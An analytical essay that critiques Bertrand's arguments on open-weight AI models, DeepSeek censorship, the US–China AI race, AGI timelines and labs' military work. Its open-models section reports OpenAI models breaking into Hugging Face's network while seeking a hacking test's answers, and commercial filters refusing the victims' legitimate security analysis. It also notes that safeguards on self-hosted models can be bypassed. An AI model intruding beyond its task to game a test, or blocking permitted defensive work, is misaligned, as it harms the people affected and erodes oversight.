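Bertrand responded to the censorship on DeepSeek's website by saying that anyone can download the model and retrain it. But DeepSeek had also trained the model itself to avoid certain subjects, and that training stays in the weights. When journalists at Wired ran R1 on their own machine in January 2025, its written-out reasoning included reminders to avoid events such as the Cultural Revolution. When TechCrunch tested a copy hosted by the American company Groq for *No, DeepSeek isn't uncensored if you run it locally* (2025), the model answered a question about the Kent State shootings in Ohio but refused one about Tiananmen Square in 1989. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, worries that such controls will spread around the world as people adopt Chinese models.

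Retraining works, as Bertrand said it would. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American AI search company, released a retrained version of R1 called R1 1776. The company picked about 300 subjects that Beijing censors, collected 40,000 prompts about them and trained R1 to answer factually. In Perplexity's tests, the new model answered questions that R1 had dodged, and did about as well as R1 at mathematics and reasoning.

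Perplexity's fix was not quite complete. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Rager and colleagues studied a smaller version of R1 1776 with 70 billion parameters. It answered freely at full precision, but some refusals in line with the Communist Party's positions returned when the researchers compressed the weights, as people routinely do to run a model on cheaper hardware. Perplexity also had engineers and a large cluster. Most people who download a model use it unchanged, so the maker's choices reach far more users than Bertrand's "anyone can" suggests.

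### Whether open models are safer

The same freedom lets people remove a model's safeguards. A company that hosts a closed model can block dangerous requests, ban the customers who make them and withdraw the model if it proves more dangerous than expected. A company that publishes a model's weights can do none of this for the copies that other people run. The US government's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (NIST, 2026) found that the Chinese model's safeguards allowed help with developing software exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. It added that users who host an open model themselves can get around its safeguards, however strong.

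This mattered less in January 2025, when Bertrand told his interviewers that he preferred open models, because R1 was not much help to a skilled hacker. By September 2026, Anthropic's security researchers were reporting that Z.ai's open model GLM-5.3 had succeeded at advanced hacking tests that its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 had failed entirely. Willison (2026) quotes their conclusion that "a meaningful threshold has clearly been crossed". Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the finding fits the general pattern of open models reaching each level of ability some months after closed ones.

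Bertrand's worry that a few billionaires will control AI is still reasonable. The June 2026 ban showed that a government can take a closed model away from its users overnight. But open weights don't give the public much say in how companies build AI. DeepSeek alone decided what to train R1 on and what it should refuse to discuss, and users could only alter the model once it was released.

The best practical case for open models came from Hugging Face. In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into part of the company's network. Its security team first tried to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. The providers' filters blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The team then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines, so no stolen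 passwords or attack data had to leave them, and finished in hours what would usually take days.

*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the intruders were OpenAI's own models, which were looking for the answers to a hacking test, and that the models that refused to help were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. So keeping weights private had not prevented the attack, and filters meant to stop attackers had hindered the victim. This supports Bertrand's argument, although an attacker could have used GLM-5.2 as freely as the defenders did. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". An American open model would also have solved its problem, as would a provider that let verified security teams past its filters.

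## The argument that there is no AI race

Some people who speak of an AI race between the United States and China mean only that companies and governments in both countries are trying to get ahead of each other. Others also predict that whoever gets there first will win a lasting prize. Still others add that their country should compete for that prize and accept large sacrifices and risks to win it. Someone can agree that the rivals are competing and still think that there is no such prize or that competing is unwise. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, accepts that AI companies are going fast and call it racing, but argues that going fast is not clearly in even their own selfish interest.

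Bertrand's title, "There is no AI race", sounds like a denial that anyone is competing. Yet he spends much of the essay showing how hard American companies compete. He denies that there is a lasting prize and that countries should fight over one, and he closes with three claims:

- A handful of labs "manufactured and amplified" the story of a race because their valuations depend on it.
- The economics of general-purpose technologies punish countries that try to win them, because the profits come from spreading the technology widely.
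- Even on the hawks' own terms, which means a race to AGI, the United States has already lost.

### Who started the talk of a race

Other writers have documented how the industry promoted the story. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the biggest technology companies pushing it in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen used it to oppose safety regulation, writing that the greatest risk of AI was that "China wins global dominance". Lawfare quotes a technology lobbyist who used it to argue for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. It also quotes Senator Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, who warned that a country behind on AI would fall behind everywhere. The story can be used to support opposite policies, since Andreessen wanted fewer rules and Amodei wants stricter export controls.

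But the labs did not invent the idea of an AI race. According to the newsletter Aventine, most accounts date it to 2017, when China's State Council set a goal for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. At the time, Anthropic did not exist and OpenAI was a small non-profit laboratory. Bertrand does not mention the Chinese plan. He has good evidence that American companies amplified the story of a race, but much less evidence that they invented it.

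He also calls the labs' influence in Washington one of the most successful cases of regulatory capture in history, meaning that the labs control the government that should be regulating them. Two months later that government forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models, which companies that had captured their regulator would not expect.

### How a race can be both unreal and lost

Bertrand's claims that there is no race and that it has been lost are consistent if the second is conditional. On this reading, he argues that there is no lasting prize and that, even if there were, the United States could no longer keep it for itself. He supports this interpretation when he writes that his point about timing is "moot", because the American strategy has failed "even if AGI were imminent".

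On that reading he is consistent, but "lost" is still too strong. If China had caught up in April, the race would have been tied, and the best measurements put its models some months behind. A tie also would not determine who builds AGI first, and hawks would see a close rival as a reason to develop AI faster. Chinese parity would refute only the hope that export controls can preserve a wide lead.

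### The AGI objection

Bertrand fairly states the main argument against his view, which is that AGI would be an agent rather than a tool like electricity. It could reason, plan and do research by itself, including designing better chips and writing its own successors. The country that controlled it would gain superhuman research capacity for its economy, armed forces and intelligence services, and would improve faster than rivals could copy it. AGI would then be the last general-purpose technology, and treating it like electricity would be "catastrophic strategic naïveté".

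He replies first that such dominance would be wrong. He asks readers outside the United States to imagine the present administration permanently having ten times its current leverage over their country. This is a good reason for a Frenchman not to want an American victory, but it does not show that victory is impossible. It also helps the hawks' case, because if whoever gets AGI first could rule everyone else, people everywhere have a strong interest in who that is, and an American who imagines Beijing with the same leverage will want the United States to get it first. Bertrand's moral point better supports an agreement that nobody should seek such power, which he does not propose.

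### Whether AGI is near

Most of his case therefore depends on timing. He writes that permanent American dominance through AGI "has no chance of happening anytime soon", because AI cannot reliably do what a competent six-year-old can. He says frontier models invent facts, lose track of long conversations and cannot reliably multiply two four-digit numbers. He also invites readers to try changing a flight through an airline's customer-service bot.

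Bertrand's arithmetic example was out of date when he wrote it. GPT-5.5, which he names in the same essay, got every question right on the US government evaluators' competition mathematics test. The customer-service bots are also weak evidence. Bertrand says they all run on current frontier AI but does not show it, and a company that answers millions of routine questions has good reason to use a cheaper model. An airline may also forbid its bot to change bookings. And a system could be very bad at rebooking flights but very good at AI research, the ability the hawks' argument depends on.

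Researchers at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, have measured something closer to that ability. They give models tasks, mostly in software, and record how long skilled people need to do the same work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models can now complete about half of tasks that take people up to 27 hours, if the answers can be checked. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour.

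AI advanced just as fast in mathematics that autumn. In November 2026 it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the field's most famous open problems. The same month OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a decades-old question about the geometry behind optimisation, as Gil Kalai reported in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False…* (November 2026). A research system running an unreleased Anthropic model also proved a major conjecture in quantum computing. Scott Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that human experts have gone through the proof and understood it. Such work is beyond any six-year-old and all but a few mathematicians.

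Bertrand's complaint about reliability has held up better. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required correct answers every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 86%. Most of the errors came from misreading images. The researchers built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so it probably overstates how often models fail easy questions in general. Even so, an assistant that fails about one of these questions in seven when consistency matters is much less reliable than a dependable employee.

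Models also remain poor at work that needs judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works best where a computer can check the answer. A computer can't check a choice of research direction in this way, and making such choices is a large part of what an AI would have to do to improve itself without help.

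Even so, "no chance" of AGI soon is no longer a defensible forecast. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Minimal AGI is roughly an AI that can do the mental work most people can do, which is a lower bar than the self-improving superintelligence that Bertrand dismisses. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, uses a more demanding definition and now expects AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026).

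Bertrand would distrust both men. He argues that AI companies need people to believe AGI is imminent, because without that belief they are just utilities with falling prices and they lose their trillion-dollar valuations. That motive is real and is a good reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't make the claim false. One way to check is to look at the companies' past forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, as what they expected in six months took between six and 18. Academic experts, professional forecasters and the public all underestimated progress. Given that record, it is reasonable to add some delay to Hassabis's forecast but not to dismiss it.

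### Whether the first to AGI would stay ahead

The hawks' argument depends on AGI arriving soon, AI speeding up AI research, and the leader keeping most of the benefit. Hawks in Washington believe this will happen, and their belief drives hundreds of billions of dollars in investment as well as the export controls, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, which questions the assumptions behind it.

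Google DeepMind has given evidence on both sides. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its progress and attributed the unusually good results of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet…* (October 2026). On 29 November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) also cites figures from the company's safety report, which show that the share of code changes written mostly by AI rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but that people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of them.

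These statements conflict less than they seem to. AI can write nearly all of a lab's code without making the lab much faster, if the slow part is deciding which experiments to run or waiting for the chips to run them. The safety report's measurement of speed deserves more weight than the chief executive's account, which would naturally stress how much AI helps.

METR found a larger effect at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues to move their forecast for superhuman AI researchers to 2027 in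 *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Outsiders cannot check much of METR's assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also thought that much of that evidence could be read in several ways.

If the estimate is right, an American lab that starts eight months ahead and works at twice the old pace would lead by 20 months of old-pace progress after a year, provided its Chinese rival stayed at the old pace. This is the runaway lead that hawks describe. But the rival will soon have models as good as those that sped up the leader, and can use them in the same way. It can also copy published methods and train on the answers of the leader's models. The gap between American and Chinese models, measured in months, has not widened since early 2025, even though each month now brings more progress than before. This is better evidence for Bertrand's argument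 than what he wrote about airline bots. It shows that followers have kept up with a moderate acceleration, but not whether they could keep up with a much larger one.

Amodei himself has doubted that self-improvement would be so decisive. In a footnote to his 2024 essay on the benefits of AI, he wrote that he expected AI to help build better AI, but that the effect would be smaller than readers might imagine because greater intelligence brings diminishing returns.

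### The charges against American labs

Bertrand accuses the American AI industry of building AI as a tool of American dominance. He starts with Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for the US military and intelligence agencies. Palantir recently published a manifesto calling for hard power built on software, and it advertises "software that dominates". He thinks the leading labs differ from Palantir mainly in their public relations. OpenAI removed a ban on military use from its policies in January 2024 and later partnered with the weapons maker Anduril to build AI for battlefield systems. Meta opened its Llama models to US national security agencies in November 2024, and Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance in February 2025.

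These cases show a whole industry moving towards military work, but not that every company shares Palantir's aims. OpenAI's project with Anduril, for example, concerned defence against drones. Bertrand gives far more space to Anthropic because he thinks its reputation for responsibility is undeserved.

Bertrand's first piece of evidence is the "entente strategy" that Amodei proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024, which he quotes accurately. In Amodei's proposal, a coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority ("the stick") and offer to share the benefits of AI ("the carrot") with countries that support its strategy to promote democracy. Bertrand describes this as military dominance plus blackmail.

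The full passage is in some ways harsher than what Bertrand quotes. Amodei wants to block or delay adversaries' access to chips and to isolate the worst of them until they give up competing. He hopes for an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed, with democracies permanently on top. But he writes of a coalition of democracies, not the United States alone, and his stated purpose is to stop authoritarian states from overpowering others and abusing their own people. He also hopes that within five to ten years of powerful AI, people in poor countries will be healthier than people in rich countries are today. "Blackmail" is a loaded word for an offer with conditions, though the distinction might matter little to a country that needed the medicine.

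People can reject the strategy without sharing Bertrand's politics. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Tegmark argues that, regardless of one's ethical or geopolitical preferences, it is fundamentally flawed and against America's own security interests.

Bertrand's second example is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, had ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons. Newspapers presented the refusal as a stand on principle. Bertrand says Anthropic was already more involved with the US military than any other lab, with a Palantir partnership, a special version of Claude for security agencies and a $200 million contract.

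He is right about that, and the company says so proudly. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company on the government's classified networks and has never objected to particular military operations. Amodei supports the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence, so the exception for surveillance protects only people in the United States. Bertrand reports this accurately, and a foreigner can fairly resent it.

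But he then says that the exceptions merely restate US law. Amodei, however, writes that some mass surveillance of Americans is currently legal because the law has not caught up, and gives the example of agencies buying records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could assemble those records into a picture of anyone's life. If the exceptions had only repeated the law, Anthropic would have given up nothing by accepting a contract for "any lawful use", and there would have been little reason for a dispute.

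Bertrand is closer to the text on weapons. He says Anthropic objects to the quality of autonomous killing machines, not their existence. Amodei does write that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", that today's AI is too unreliable for them, and that Anthropic offered to help improve it. But Bertrand leaves out Amodei's point that the weapons also need oversight and guardrails that don't yet exist.

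Bertrand's weakest suggestion is that the dispute may have been a "PR operation". Less than two weeks earlier, the Wall Street Journal had reported that the Pentagon used Claude in capturing Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, and Bertrand wonders whether Anthropic wanted to distract people from this. But a company hiding its military work would be very unlikely to list "operational planning" and "cyber operations" among its services in the statement that made the dispute famous. The dispute also harmed Anthropic. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) recounts that President Trump announced Anthropic's removal from all federal systems and that the department designated it a supply chain risk on 4 March. Amodei said the company would go to court, though he added that it had "much more in common" with the department than differences. Bertrand published seven weeks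 later and did not mention the designation.

### Whether Bertrand takes China's side

After listing the American companies' faults, Bertrand declines to cheer for "team China", but a few lines later he praises China's "infinitely better posture". The two statements are compatible if he is praising openness, a policy that China follows and any country could adopt.

Bertrand does not apply the standard evenly, however. Llama was the best-known family of open-weight models from an American company, and he mentions it only because Meta let the US military use it. Anyone can also use DeepSeek's open models, including the Chinese military, and he sees no problem with that. He describes each country's fear that the other will use AI for surveillance and domination, and says that China's fear is justified, but does not ask whether America's is.

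Bertrand condemns American companies for surveillance and military work in great detail but leaves out China's record. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (Human Rights Watch, 2019) examined a police app in Xinjiang that collected detailed personal data and flagged residents for investigation, often for lawful behaviour. China's defence white paper of the same year described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon. Bertrand need not conclude that China is worse than the United States, but a comparison that omits China's record cannot support a word like "infinitely".

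Beijing also competes, though not always for the same things as Washington. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) says the shortage of chips and the government's own priorities push Chinese developers to compete on things other than raw capability. Green European Journal's *Beyond the Race* (2026) describes Beijing as concentrating on the spread of AI and on influence abroad. That supports Bertrand's view that the two countries are not simply competing to reach AGI, but influence abroad is also something countries compete for. CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026) reported that both governments were courting partners in Southeast Asia in September 2026 while they looked for common ground on AI's risks. Some Chinese developers also want AGI. Bertrand quotes a DeepSeek researcher's promise that "AGI belongs to everyone" as proof of generosity, but the promise also indicates that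 the company is trying to build AGI.

### What Chinese philosophers fear

In October 2026 Bertrand turned from who leads in AI to what it might do to people. He begins his essay on Chinese thinkers by complaining that Westerners discuss AI like the frog in the Chinese fable, who mistakes the view from the bottom of his well for the whole sky. He argues that they assume intelligence is what makes us human, so a more intelligent machine feels like a threat to their existence. In Confucian thought, the defining human quality is *ren*, which means both benevolence and humaneness.

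Bertrand's free opening mostly introduces other people's ideas. Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, warns that making AI share human values "may very well be a suicidal mistake". This contradicts the aim of much Western safety research, but only paying subscribers can read Zhao's reasons. Zhao also thinks that people can at least fight the bad consequences of AI, but that humanity "may die of all the good things AI creates". Liu Yongmou, of Renmin University in Beijing, worries more about humans becoming like machines than about machines becoming like humans.

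Bertrand traces Liu's worry to the *Zhuangzi*, a Taoist classic more than two thousand years old. In it, an old gardener who waters his vegetables jar by jar refuses a labour-saving device, because people who use machines develop a "machine-heart" that schemes and calculates. Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, wants nearly the reverse, which is to give machines a heart, in the Chinese sense of a faculty that both thinks and cares. So the Chinese thinkers disagree, and Zhu's institute is named after general artificial intelligence, which Bertrand had called a matter of faith in April.

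Bertrand calls Zhao perhaps the most original thinker on AI that his readers have never read, but he does not say that Zhao is right, and he tells readers they may disagree with all of these thinkers. He gives his own view on one point, calling it a "false premise" that a person is worth only what they are useful for, and cites a tree in Taoist literature that survived because nobody had a use for its wood. Whether that premise is true matters much more if AI can soon do most people's work. In April he thought AI could not match a six-year-old, and by October he was asking whether "our predicted uselessness" might be a blessing.
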